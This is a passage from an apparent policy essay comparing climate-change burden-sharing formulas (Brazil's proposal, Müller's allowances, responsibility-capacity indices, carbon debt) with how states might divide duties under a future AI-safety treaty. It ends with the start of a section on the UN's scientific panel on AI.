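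Researchers often report land-use emissions separately. The Global Carbon Project's *The Latest GCB Data (2026)* provides national fossil emissions and national land-use emissions in different files. *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges* (Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) calculates countries' contributions without land use and shows land use separately in the global total. On that basis, China produced 22% of emissions between 1990 and 2023, and the main developed countries together produced 33%.

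For climate, separate reporting seems the best starting point because it keeps a large error out of the fossil figures without hiding the emissions. But a separate account may never lead to any duty. A treaty could address this by giving forest countries their own deforestation targets, with financial help, and by setting a date after which the cautious default would apply.

### What AI developers contribute without a clear record

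AI has several contributions that are real but hard to measure, and each seems to call for a different response.

Published research is one contribution that a formula counting only training compute would miss. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Once it was published, anyone could use it and there was no way to withdraw it. Holding the researchers' home state responsible for it would be difficult and probably unwise. Nobody can say how much of today's AI risk results from one paper, and the same paper made many useful systems possible. Assigning responsibility for published research would also encourage developers to keep their methods secret, which would make AI development harder to monitor. Excluding such research is therefore the best response, although it favours the states whose scientists shaped the field.

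Undeclared and military programmes are a different problem, because the uncertainty is deliberate. Satellite images can show a cleared forest, but not what a data centre is computing. The case for a cautious default is strongest here. Suppose inspectors know that state C has enough chips for 100 units of training compute, but C declares only 60. State D declares 100 units, which inspectors confirm. C's share of the two states' total is 37.5% on its own figures, but 50% if the treaty counts all of its capacity as training. C could lower its share again by letting inspectors confirm that the other chips were running finished models.

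Some governments would accept the higher share to protect a military secret, but secrecy would no longer reduce their duties. The default would fail if a state could hide the chips themselves, so it depends on good records of who buys them.

Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models trained on outputs from its larger R1 model. It built them on open-weight models from Alibaba and the American company Meta, so companies in two countries contributed to some of them. If the original model took 1,000 units of compute and the distilled one took 10, counting only the 10 may greatly understate what the second developer gained, but adding the original 1,000 would count the same compute twice.

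Separate reporting suits distilled models better. Developers could declare which models they had distilled, and evaluators could test what the new model can do, whatever it cost to train. The declarations would be hard to check when a developer had used a rival's outputs without permission. A treaty could apply its strictest testing requirements to any capable model whose origins the developer could not document.

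### Could safety research count as a removal?

If a country can offset emissions by growing trees, a state might ask for similar credit for research that makes AI safer. This would give governments a reason to fund work that benefits everyone, but forest credits depend on several conditions that safety research meets poorly.

A removal has to reduce the existing stock. A tonne of carbon that a tree absorbs is no longer in the air, whoever emitted it. Some safety work similarly reduces existing risk, such as when researchers find a way to block a common attack and developers install it in models already in use. But most safety research makes future models less dangerous, which is closer to avoiding an emission than to removing carbon. It may do nothing about the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

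The credit also needs a unit. Foresters can measure a tree and estimate its carbon, but nobody knows how much AI safety research offsets a given amount of training compute. Spending is easy to count, but using it as the unit would invite the same relabelling as managed land. A state could describe ordinary work on making models reliable as safety research and claim credit for what its companies would have done anyway.

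Even genuine safety research can add to the risk. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems using human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, which also made it much more useful. ChatGPT's success then drew far more money into building larger models. It is unclear whether to count the method as a credit or a charge.

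Governments could discount such credits heavily, as they did with forest management. If a state used 100 units of compute and claimed 30 units of safety credit, an 85% discount would reduce the credit to 4.5 units. The discount would limit abuse but also remove most of the incentive to do the research. A separate duty to fund safety research and publish the results would preserve the incentive without letting any state use the work as permission to build more dangerous models.

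## From a share of the cause to a share of the duty

Suppose governments settled every dispute about start dates, gases and land use, and agreed that a certain state had caused 5% of the warming. To conclude that this state owes 5% of the emission cuts, or 5% of the money, they would still need to assume that a state's duty to help solve a problem is proportional to its share in causing it.

Shortly after MATCH finished calculating how much countries had contributed to warming, Müller, Höhne and Ellermann (2009), in *Differentiating (historic) responsibilities for climate change*, warned against skipping the step from cause to duty. They argued that a country's contribution shows how relevant it is to the problem, which is different from how morally responsible it is.

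The premise also claims both that larger contributors owe more and that they owe in strict proportion to their contribution. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second, just as most governments tax high incomes at higher rates than low ones.

### Other grounds for a duty

Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, compares the premise with its rivals. The premise is appealing because it ties the duty to the process that causes the harm. But it ignores whether a state has the means to fulfil the duty, and it works only if emitters had some control over their actions and some knowledge of the consequences. The argument from excusable ignorance is that they lacked this knowledge.

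One alternative to historical responsibility is ability to pay. It avoids arguments about past ignorance and changed borders because it depends only on what a state has now. Page objects that it treats clean and wasteful development alike. Based on Page's population figures, Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person between 1900 and the mid-2000s, and Australia about 580. Australians had slightly higher incomes, so a rule based on wealth would still require each of them to pay more than each German.

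A rule based on benefit would give a reason for rich states to pay beyond the fact that they can. On this view, states that still profit from their predecessors' overuse of the atmosphere are like someone who collects interest on stolen money, and their duty ends when they have repaired the harm or given up the benefit. But nobody can separate the wealth that came from burning fossil fuels from the rest. Page suggests using the value of buildings, machines and other produced assets, which in 1994 was $62,000 per person in North America and $4,000 in South Asia. A country that built its factories with hydroelectric power would score as highly as one that used coal, though, so this is closer to a measure of overall wealth than of benefit from emissions.

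Two further considerations concern people more than states. Neumayer's rule gives each person an equal claim on the atmosphere, so a country owes only for what it has used beyond its population's share. And if basic needs come first, no country should have to pay for climate policy with money that its people need for food or medicine.

### Australia and Mexico

These grounds give very different results when two states have contributed about equally but one is rich with a small population and the other is poorer and more populous. In Page's data, Australia emitted 11.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1900 and 2004, and Mexico emitted 11.5 billion. Australia had 20.6 million people with an average income of $35,547, and Mexico had 109.6 million with an average of $12,177. The table divides a joint duty between them in four ways.

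| Basis of the duty | Australia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 51% | 49% |
| Total national income | 35% | 65% |
| Income above $7,500 per person | 53% | 47% |
| Emissions above an equal share per person | 100% | 0% |

Ability to pay can put more of the duty on a poorer country if it is measured by total income, as in the second row. Mexico has so many people that its total income is almost twice Australia's, so this rule would give it nearly two-thirds of the duty, more than a rule based on contribution alone. The third row corrects for this by leaving out the first $7,500 of each person's income. This also protects basic needs, and a country whose average income was below $7,500 would owe nothing on this simple calculation.

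The last row is based on an equal share of about 180 tonnes per person, which is the 1,200 billion tonnes that people have emitted since 1750 divided by the world's population in 2007. Mexico had emitted about 105 tonnes per person, so it owed nothing.

Contribution does fairly well in this case. If the two countries split a $10 billion bill by past emissions, each Australian would pay about $250, or 0.7% of the average Australian income, and each Mexican about $45, or 0.4% of the average Mexican income. It would do worse if the populous country were much poorer, which is not rare. *Negligence, Strict Liability, and Responsibility for Climate Change*, a paper from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, finds that on some measures poor countries are responsible for most past emissions.

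### Müller's allowances

Müller and colleagues wanted to keep contribution as the starting point but adjust it for morally relevant facts. Ellermann, Höhne and Müller (2011), in *Differentiating historical responsibilities for climate change*, explain the method and apply it to MATCH's data. It works like a tax allowance. Before calculating a country's share, they subtract emissions for which nobody should have to answer:

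responsibility = emissions − (harmless emissions per person × population)

One method of measuring historical responsibility assumes that the world can emit 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without harm, roughly the amount that the oceans absorb, or about 1.1 tonnes per person at the 2005 population. Responsibility measured this way is called "strict" because it makes no allowance for ignorance. A "limited" version also leaves out all emissions before 1990.

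| Country or group | Contribution since 1890 | Strict responsibility | Limited responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I (industrialised) countries | 54.5% | 64% | 53% |
| United States | 19.7% | 25.6% | 20.1% |
| China | 10.8% | 6.4% | 12% |
| India | 3.9% | 0.3% | about 1% |

India's share falls by more than 90% when the calculation moves from contribution to strict responsibility, because India has a sixth of the world's people and its allowance covers almost everything it emitted. China's share nearly doubles from the strict version to the limited one, because most of its growth came late.

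In a further variant, Ellermann and colleagues replace the ordinary allowance with 2 tonnes a year for everyone living on less than a dollar a day. The industrialised countries' share rises by only half a percentage point, and raising the poverty line to two dollars makes no significant difference either. Protecting the very poorest adds almost nothing to other countries' shares because they emit so little.

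Dividing each country's emissions by its population would be simpler, but it obscures how much each country contributed to the problem. Ellermann and colleagues note that China and Latvia had the same emissions per person, although China's total was 500 times larger. National averages also obscure the high emissions of rich people in poor countries.

The weak point is the amount treated as harmless. Other estimates go up to 14.7 billion tonnes a year, and an allowance that large would probably have eliminated India's share. The oceans also absorb so much only because earlier emissions have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Calling 7 billion tonnes harmless is therefore partly a decision about fairness, even though the number comes from science.

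### The responsibility and capacity index

Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework from the research groups EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), combines past emissions with ability to pay. Its successor, SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, is an online tool that gives each country a responsibility and capacity index. In its simplest form, the index is a weighted average:

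index = w × share of responsibility + (1 − w) × share of capacity

Responsibility means cumulative emissions since a start date, and capacity means income. Both exclude amounts below a development threshold, so people still escaping poverty add nothing to their country's duty. The user chooses the weight w, the start date and how steeply the duty rises with income. A version that Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) calls "high equity" counts from 1850, weights responsibility and capacity equally, and adds a luxury threshold of $50,000.

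Australia and Mexico show how the index works. With a threshold of $7,500, about 79% of Australian income is above the threshold, compared with 38% of Mexican income, and Australia has 53% of the two countries' combined capacity. If the same percentages of their emissions count, Australia's share of responsibility is 68%. When capacity and responsibility are weighted equally, Australia's index is 61% and Mexico's is 39%.

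Changing the weights on responsibility and capacity can only move Australia's share between 53% and 68%. Removing the threshold would lower it to 43%, and raising the threshold to $10,000 would increase it to 75%. The threshold may therefore matter more than the weights, at least for countries like these.

The example treats everyone in a country as earning the average income, but the real framework counts each person's income separately. Suppose half of a country's people earn $2,000 each and the other half earn $14,000. The average is $8,000, only $500 above the $7,500 threshold. But the richer half earn $6,500 more than the threshold, which averages $3,250 per person across the whole population. Counting individuals therefore gives unequal countries a larger duty, and would raise Mexico's share.

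Page objects that the framework never explains why its weights are better than any others. Page's own proposal uses each principle for a different purpose. Ability to pay determines which states take part, and exempts 58 of the poorest, with a combined population of 980 million. Contribution then sets the basic shares, and benefit raises or lowers them. This proposal has no explicit weights, but somebody would still have to decide how much a given benefit should raise a state's share, which would in effect set a weight.

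### Producers and consumers

Every figure so far assigns emissions to the country where they occurred. The alternative, consumption accounting, assigns them to the country where people use the goods:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

China, the largest exporter, emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and estimates from trade data in the early 2020s put its consumption emissions roughly a tenth lower. Switzerland emits about 33 million tonnes a year at home, based on a comparison in *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (Weber, Brunner and Knutti, 2026). Estimates from trade data put its consumption emissions about three times higher. Counting emissions by consumption removes around a billion tonnes from China's total, far more than Switzerland's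 entire footprint, but it changes Switzerland's relative position much more.

The case for consumption accounting is that buyers benefit from the goods, and that a country can otherwise lower its emissions by closing factories and importing the same goods. The case against it is that a country has limited control over emissions abroad. Switzerland can tax an imported machine, but it cannot close the coal plant that powered the factory where the machine was made.

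Other methods also consider who benefits financially from emissions. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, point out that Norway, Saudi Arabia and Australia would have heavier duties if governments counted the fuel that countries extract or the income they earn from emissions. Ellermann and colleagues split part of developing countries' emissions since 1990 equally between those countries and industrialised ones. This raised the industrialised countries' share by 3 percentage points and lowered China's by 1.3. The effect almost disappears when the count starts in 1890.

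Consumption accounting for AI would assign a model's risk to the countries where people use it. This makes some sense for ordinary misuse, because those countries can police their own users. But it would also make India answer for how a company in California trained and secured its model, which India's government has little influence over. When control and benefit lie with different states, control seems the better guide for assigning safety duties, and benefit may be a reasonable guide for payments.

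### Fair shares and carbon debt

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own emissions target. Much recent research compares these targets with each country's fair share of a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a limit such as 1.5°C.

Weber and colleagues corrected these budgets to match the way governments report their emissions, particularly from managed forests. This roughly halved the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C at the start of 2024, to 109 billion tonnes, which they expect to run out by 2027. They then shared out the budget in five ways, all of which count emissions since 1990. By 2025, between 64 and 85 of the 197 parties to the climate convention had used up their fair share. The United States had used up its share by about 2000.

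In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had never calculated a national carbon budget. The court used an estimate of 0.44 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, which assumed equal shares per person. Weber and colleagues' corrections reduce this to 0.30 billion, and a newer estimate of the global budget reduces it to 0.06 billion. Switzerland's planned emissions exceed its share under almost every rule they tried. A court can rely on that agreement between rules because it only has to decide whether one country has done enough, but treaty negotiators have to choose a number for each country. Weber and colleagues think that arguing over national budgets might even obstruct negotiations.

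Robiou du Pont and colleagues found a hidden bias in most earlier studies, which start each country's fair path from its current emissions and lower it gradually. When researchers update such a study, a country that has failed to cut emissions gets a new, higher starting point, so its target looks more reasonable. A 20-year transition improves the positions of Canada and Australia by nine places each in a ranking of G20 countries by how far their targets fall short. AI limits that started from each state's current computing power and tightened slowly would have the same flaw.

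Robiou du Pont and colleagues also avoid averaging responsibility and capacity. In one of their two methods, capacity determines who may keep emitting, and responsibility determines who must remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each country's share of the permitted emissions is proportional to its population divided by its income per person. Using Page's figures, Mexico would get 94% of the two countries' joint allowance and Australia 6%. This split is much harsher on Australia than any weighting of the index above, although both are meant to reflect ability to pay.

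Critics fault the Climate Equity Reference Calculator for basing its targets on forecasts of what countries would emit without climate policy. The forecasts for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are so high that the calculator implies these countries have a right to international support, despite their wealth.

Once the budget is gone, there is nothing left to share, but countries can still owe for having taken too much. Pelz, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility*, calculate this as follows:

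carbon debt = past emissions + expected emissions until net zero − fair share of the budget

One way to calculate a region's carbon debt is to compare its fossil and industrial emissions from 1990 onward with an equal share per person. On this basis, if North America reached net zero by 2050, its debt would be about 201 billion tonnes. Eastern Asia's would be about 101 billion, although it has roughly four times as many people. Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia would have no debt this century in the scenarios where every region reaches net zero.

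The debt depends on what countries do next. If they keep their pledges, the regions still within their shares in 2030 will have caused only 3% of the excess by 2050. Under current policies, those regions will have caused 40% of it by 2100. Pelz and colleagues also point out that young people in the indebted regions would have to remove carbon that their parents and grandparents emitted.

The choice of principle has large financial consequences. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fair shares would require between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in international payments in 2030. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) prices the damage from emissions between 1960 and 2015, and finds that middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies have also built up considerable debts. A rule based only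 on contribution would require these countries to pay large sums whether or not they could afford to.

### Which basis suits which AI duty

Page and the Robiou du Pont group both found it easier to give each principle its own task than to combine them into one share. That seems right for AI too, because the duties states might accept differ so much.

The basis for payment should depend on what the money is for. Contribution is the natural basis for compensation when investigators cannot identify a single developer. A fund to prevent harm, for example by training evaluators in poorer countries, needs reliable payers, so ability to pay is a better basis. Benefit is a stronger basis for AI than for climate, because AI revenue is recent and companies already keep accounts of it, whereas nobody can trace the wealth that came from nineteenth-century coal. But a levy on revenue would not reward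 care, because it would charge a safe product as much as a dangerous one that earned the same revenue.

**Restraint on further development** should depend more on what a developer is able and planning to do now than on its history, because a newcomer with no past contribution may be about to train a dangerous system.

Equal shares per person would be a poor basis for restraint, since giving every population the same right to train frontier models could create more places where something might go wrong. Müller's method gives each person an equal allowance of harmless emissions. This suggests that equal shares would be better applied to the relatively harmless part of AI, such as computing power to run models that have passed safety tests.

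The duty to admit inspectors cannot be divided among states, because inspectors who may enter only 60% of a data centre cannot inspect it properly. The duty should apply to every site that could train a dangerous model, whichever country hosts it. States could still divide the cost of the inspectors by ability to pay.

A state's duty to help other states depends on having something to give, such as money, trained evaluators or secure computing facilities. The duty can also rest on a promise. Ellermann and colleagues imagine that Jane agrees to cut her emissions and John agrees to cover her costs. If the cuts never happen because John did not pay, he shares the blame for emissions he did not produce. Similarly, a rich state that promised to fund safety testing abroad and then withdrew the money would be partly responsible for a failure that testing could have caught.

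Exemptions based on basic needs require more care in AI than in climate policy. Exempting the poorest countries from emission cuts has little effect on the climate, because they emit so little. They should likewise be exempt from paying for AI safety. But if a treaty also exempted them from safety standards, developers could move there, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". The poorest countries should therefore have to meet the standards, with other states paying the costs of compliance.

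### The problem of the least careful developer

Climate duties are easier to divide because every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere. Governments can share a cut of 100 tonnes in whatever proportion they think fair without changing the result.

Preventing an AI catastrophe may not work like this. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety has elements of three kinds of public good that economists distinguish. Some goods depend on everybody's total effort, as the repair of the ozone layer did. Others, such as epidemic control, depend on the weakest link, because one country with poor disease surveillance can let an epidemic spread to all the rest. A third kind needs only one success, such as a mathematical method for proving that a system is safe, which everyone could then use.

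Proportional shares are a problem when one state is much less careful than the others. Suppose that developers in each of four careful states have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that those in a fifth, careless state have a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.4%. That chance falls only to 5.2% if all four careful states halve their risk, but to 2.9% if the careless state alone halves its own.

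Suppose the careless state started late and has done only 2% of the world's training. A formula based on past compute would give the other four 98% of the duty. They might spend enormous sums and leave the danger almost unchanged.

Thresholds make this worse. In the next example, any training run of more than 100 units can produce a dangerous system. Three states plan runs of 400, 200 and 130 units. They agree to give up 240 units in total, split 60:30:10 according to their past contributions.

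| State | Planned run | Cut | Run after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 units | 144 units | 256 units |
| B | 200 units | 72 units | 128 units |
| C | 130 units | 24 units | 106 units |

Even if every state keeps its promise and total compute falls by a third, all three training runs can still be above the danger level. A climate treaty that cut emissions by a third would at least have slowed warming by a corresponding amount.

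Trading permits would not help either. Under a climate treaty, Britain can pay India to cut a tonne of emissions on its behalf. If a careless AI developer bought permits from a careful one, the permits would balance and the careless developer would carry on as before.

This argument has limits. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and if states' risks were all about the same size, proportional cuts would make more sense. Some harms, such as automated fraud, also build up from many sources. The most advanced states also influence the others. Newcomers often copy published methods, so restraint by the leaders could delay dangerous systems everywhere, and it might ease the pressure on their rivals to hurry. A large duty for the leaders can therefore be justified, but more by their present influence than by their share of past compute.

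Where the weakest link does matter, a treaty would need the same minimum standard for every developer able to cause a catastrophe, regardless of its country's history, and shares would apply mainly to the cost of bringing everyone up to that standard. But a fund that sent the most money to the least careful states would give governments a reason to stay careless, much as Brazil's clean development fund would have offered the most to the developing countries that polluted most. Paying for specific things, such as evaluators, secure facilities and inspections, would reduce that incentive, because a government could not easily spend the money on anything else.

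## Why governments never adopted a formula

Brazil kept arguing for its idea at UN meetings for years after Kyoto, but it asked for less over time. In 1998 it still wanted a formula that based future emissions cuts on past contributions to warming. By 2013 it wanted only a table that governments could consult while setting their own targets. Brazil's opponents first questioned the data, then the principle, and finally whether the subject belonged on the agenda.

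### Bonn, 1998 and 2008

The convention's scientific advisory body discussed the method in Bonn in June 1998. According to IISD's *Highlights from the Meetings of the FCCC Subsidiary Bodies* (1998), an issue of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China supported the method, while the European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia questioned the data on past emissions and were concerned about indicators that ignored the rate of change.

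These were fair concerns, since Brazil had only rough estimates of early emissions and had conceded that temperature was not the best guide to the damage from rapid warming. Switzerland raised the more basic question of how the proposal could fit under the convention at all, which the meeting did not answer. Its draft conclusions, which the UNFCCC circulated on 11 June, noted that scientists in several countries were still investigating the method. The dispute about who should cut emissions thus became a research project, and for the next ten years no government had to accept or reject the principle behind the proposal.

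The research ended with MATCH's report, which the advisory body considered in Bonn in June 2008. Brazil said the work could inform the talks on what would follow Kyoto's first targets when they expired in 2012. The United States replied that governments should not base commitments on historical responsibility, an objection that better data could not have resolved.

The conclusions satisfied both sides because they left open whether to use the results. According to the UNFCCC, governments agreed that the work had "established robust methodologies to quantify historical contributions to climate change", although the emissions data were still uncertain, particularly for land use. They added that the results "may be relevant" elsewhere, and a footnote named the two groups then negotiating future commitments. Governments closed the item without asking either group to use the results. Four speakers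 had made statements on it, compared with 22 on fuel for ships and aircraft at the same session.

### The 2009 briefing

In June 2009, one of those two groups held a briefing on historical responsibility. *Developing countries call for historical responsibility as basis for Copenhagen Outcome* (Stilwell and Lim, 2009) reports that the presenters agreed on who was responsible but used different measures.

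| Speaker's country or organisation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Contribution to warming | Annex I (industrialised) countries would be responsible for 90% of the warming by 2100 if concentrations had stayed at their 2000 level |
| China | Cumulative emissions per person | The gap between Annex I and developing countries grew from 591 tonnes in 1990 to 717 in 2005 |
| India | Emissions since 1850 above 2 tonnes per person a year | The US target would be 85% of its 1990 emissions below zero, and Britain's 146% below zero |
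| Bolivia | A "climate debt" for overusing the atmosphere and for the harm done | Industrialised countries would owe deep cuts, money and technology |
| South Centre, an organisation of developing countries | Emissions above an equal share | Industrialised countries would owe about $24 trillion |

Martin Khor of the South Centre calculated the last figure, roughly $24 trillion, from the excess emissions of Annex I countries. These countries had emitted 240 billion tonnes of carbon since 1800, 159 billion more than their equal share of 81 billion. That excess equals nearly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which he valued at $40 a tonne.

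China's and India's measures both take population into account, which favours countries with more than a billion people, but Brazil's formula does not. So even if the industrialised countries had accepted the principle in 2009, its supporters would still have had to choose between measures that gave very different results. Australia told the meeting that no single metric could describe a country's responsibilities and capabilities, and that developing countries' share of emissions was growing.

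### Warsaw, 2013

Brazil tried again on 19 September 2013, when it asked for a place on the agenda of that November's climate conference in Warsaw. Governments were then negotiating a new agreement for 2015. The Government of Brazil's *Development of a Reference Methodology on Historical Responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013) proposed that each country decide for itself how much to cut, taking into account its own historical responsibility and that of every other country.

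By the advisory body's next session, in June 2014, the IPCC would develop a simple method covering all the Kyoto gases and all sectors from 1850 onwards. Governments would supply estimates of their past emissions by 1 September, and an expert group would then calculate each country's contribution to the rise in temperature.

The choice of sectors is notable because it included deforestation. Brazil's 1997 illustration had left that out, and counting it raised Brazil's own share.

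*SBSTA*, Chiew's report for the Third World Network, gives the objections that delegates raised on 11 November and Brazil's answers to them. The network campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

| Objection | Who raised it | Brazil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The group negotiating the 2015 agreement should deal with it | EU, Canada, Switzerland, Norway, Israel | That group was not the place for such technical work |
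| The IPCC would take too long | United States, EU, Australia, Canada, New Zealand | Delegations could not answer for the IPCC |
| It covered only one aspect of the problem | United States, Canada | It would produce "a reference table and not an indicator for commitments" |
| It would make countries less ambitious | United States, Canada | No direct answer |

India, China, Cuba, Venezuela and Bolivia spoke in favour. Two days later the G77 and China, the developing countries' main negotiating bloc, adopted the proposal as its own. *U.S., EU, Reject Brazilian Call for Climate Equity Metric* (Morales, 2013) put the number of supporting countries at 130. Brazil's lead envoy, José Antonio Marcondes de Carvalho, complained that opponents "flatly reject that possibility of at least discussing it".

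According to the UNFCCC report of the session, the advisory body could not discuss the issue because there was no consensus to do so. Governments had never agreed on voting rules for the climate talks, so in practice a determined minority could keep a subject off the agenda without winning a vote. Developing countries used the same power that week to block a negotiating group on agriculture because they feared it would lead to emission limits on farming.

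The objection about time was serious. The IPCC was still finishing a major assessment, and the United States said the new work would take at least two years. But MATCH had already tested a method, and governments had called such methods robust five years earlier, so an expert group outside the IPCC could probably have updated the figures before 2015.

Switzerland denied that developed countries had refused to engage. At the closing session, it said it had been ready to develop a different approach that would also cover capacity and current and future emissions, Chiew reports in *SBSTA concludes with divergences over several issues*. The EU also wanted past, present and future emissions considered together. ECO, a newsletter that environmental groups publish at the talks, partly agreed. It called historical responsibility one of five indicators of fairness and described Brazil's proposal as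 "a bit limited", but welcomed it as a way to start work on all five. Delegates could have widened the proposal this way in the negotiating group that Brazil had asked for.

### What Paris kept

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the part of Brazil's Warsaw plan that let governments choose their own targets, but it left out the common table of responsibility.

Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each country submits a "nationally determined contribution" every five years. Each contribution is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect common but differentiated responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances". Developed countries should continue to take the lead. Each government explains why it considers its target fair, and can choose the measure that makes the target look best. A review every five years assesses the world's collective progress, but not whether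 any individual country has done its share.

This arrangement avoided the argument that had blocked a formula, and it brought in countries that had no targets under Kyoto, including China and India. But nobody ensures that the national targets add up to the collective goal, whereas Kyoto's negotiators had at least agreed on binding numbers. Governments were still submitting their third round of targets under this system when they met for the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, and they left without a method for dividing the effort.

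### The court's opinion of July 2025

Some governments had meanwhile taken the question to the International Court of Justice through the UN General Assembly, which asked what obligations states have on climate change. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations and the consequences of breaking them.

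The Court also relied on a much older duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. ReliefWeb explains that the test is due diligence, so a state can meet the duty by taking enough care, even if it fails to prevent the harm. How much care is enough depends on the state's capabilities and resources. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the Court also applied due diligence to the Paris Agreement, in line with countries' differentiated responsibilities. Governments are therefore not free to choose any target they like.

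The Court said that an equitable division of the burden should take account of states' historical and current emissions. It thought scientists could determine each state's total contribution. It also said that a state's status as developed or developing is not fixed, which weakens the case for permanent lists like those of 1992. But it gave no weights and calculated no shares. The opinion still strengthens the duty to act, because a judge can find that a state has been careless without knowing what percentage it owes.

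### Which explanation fits

The main reason governments gave in 1998 was missing science, which explains the delay better than it explains why they never adopted a formula. If missing science had been the obstacle, agreement on the methods in 2008 should have led to negotiations on how to use them. Instead, governments closed the agenda item. At the 2009 briefing, Paraguay called the science behind climate debt nearly indisputable and asked what to do about its political implications. Australia still cited limited data that year, with some reason, but poor data had not stopped governments from accepting Kyoto targets that were not based on any formula.

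No vote took place, but the positions countries took fit their national interests. Of the eight parties in the table of Warsaw objections, all but Israel were industrialised parties with Annex I duties, and every country that Chiew records as speaking in favour was a developing country.

Governments compare a formula with what they expect to get by negotiating, and Australia, the United States and Japan expected to do better by negotiating. Brazil's 1997 illustration gave Australia a smaller cut than the flat rate would have, but at Kyoto Australia bargained for permission to increase its emissions by 8%. The United States and Japan accepted smaller cuts at Kyoto than Brazil's illustration had given them.

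Brazil's conduct is harder to explain by self-interest alone, since its 2013 proposal would have drawn attention to its deforestation. That would have done Brazil little harm, though, because the table was not binding on any state.

Fear of liability affected American policy. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the US envoy Todd Stern accepted that his country had played a historical role but rejected any "sense of guilt or culpability or reparations", according to Scientific American's *Copenhagen*. He said people had been "blissfully ignorant" of the greenhouse effect for most of the time since the Industrial Revolution. Six months earlier, Khor had shown that a share of emissions could readily be converted into a bill for trillions of dollars.

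The evidence from Warsaw is weaker, because Chiew records no delegate there who mentioned liability, and Brazil's text did not ask for compensation. The clearest sign of concern about liability came in Paris, where governments stated in the decision adopting the agreement that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. They would hardly have insisted on that sentence if the risk had not worried some of them. The 2025 opinion gives them more reason to worry, because it describes failures to protect the climate as "wrongful", which opens the way to claims for reparations, according to JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025). A country's share of the warming would not prove that it had been careless, but it could help a court decide how much each careless country should pay.

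The opponents' most reasonable argument was that emissions from large developing countries were growing. Stern cited a forecast that developing countries would account for 97% of the growth in emissions up to 2030, with about half of it coming from China. "Emissions are emissions," he said. China's negotiator, Su Wei, had already said that developing countries' historical responsibility was low. Both statements were correct, but Stern was talking about new emissions and Su about the accumulated total.

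The argument also began before China became the largest emitter. In Bonn in June 1998, while one committee discussed Brazil's method, the United States told another that it wanted a way out of "the static world created by the Annex I list". China replied that developing countries would accept no new commitments under any guise. This dispute explains why industrialised countries would not accept a formula that gave targets only to them, but not why they refused to discuss a table that covered every country and would have shown China's contribution growing.

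Self-interest therefore best explains why governments never adopted a formula. Liability and China's growth mattered largely because they affected what a formula would cost each government. Better science may even have made agreement harder, because a government could hope for a small share while the method was in doubt. By 2008 each could see roughly how large its share would be.

### Three lessons for an AI treaty

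Climate negotiators commissioned the calculation before deciding what it was for, and after ten years they had a sound method but no agreed use for it. An obvious lesson is to agree on how a number will be used before anyone computes it. States might decide, for example, to use their shares of training compute only to divide the cost of an inspectorate.

Warsaw shows the limits of this advice. Brazil stated a modest use for the figures in advance, but its opponents did not trust that the use would stay limited. They had some reason for doubt, since Brazil also wrote in its submission that the figures could serve as a reference when governments considered one another's pledges. Agreement in advance is also easier when nobody knows the result, and the United States already knows that it would have a large share of AI development. A treaty could make the limit more credible by capping any state's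 share and barring the use of the figures in claims for compensation.

A second lesson is to separate expert questions from political ones. The climate talks did this rather well. MATCH tested the models and showed governments how each start date or choice of gases would affect the results, without telling them which to prefer. But the talks had no set way to return the results to negotiators. An AI treaty should name the body that will receive the results and the date by which it must decide. It could also set a provisional division of costs that applies until states agree on another, so that states cannot keep the status quo just by blocking a decision.

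The third lesson, to fix a rule for updates, has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from outside the climate talks. UN members divide the organisation's regular budget by a formula based mainly on national income, with reductions for poorer countries and a maximum of 22% for any state. They recalculate the shares every three years. China's share rose from about 1% in 2000 to about 20% in 2025. The 1992 climate lists, by contrast, still place China among the developing countries.

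The budget formula also shows that governments can adopt one. It has advantages that an AI formula would lack, because it divides a known and fairly small sum according to ability to pay, without assigning blame. An AI treaty could copy it most closely for shared costs. States would find regular updates much harder to accept for limits on development, since a rising state would know that its success would trigger the next restriction. They would have to agree on the update rule early, before it became obvious which state would be restricted next.

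### Could the UN's scientific panel do the calculation?

The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

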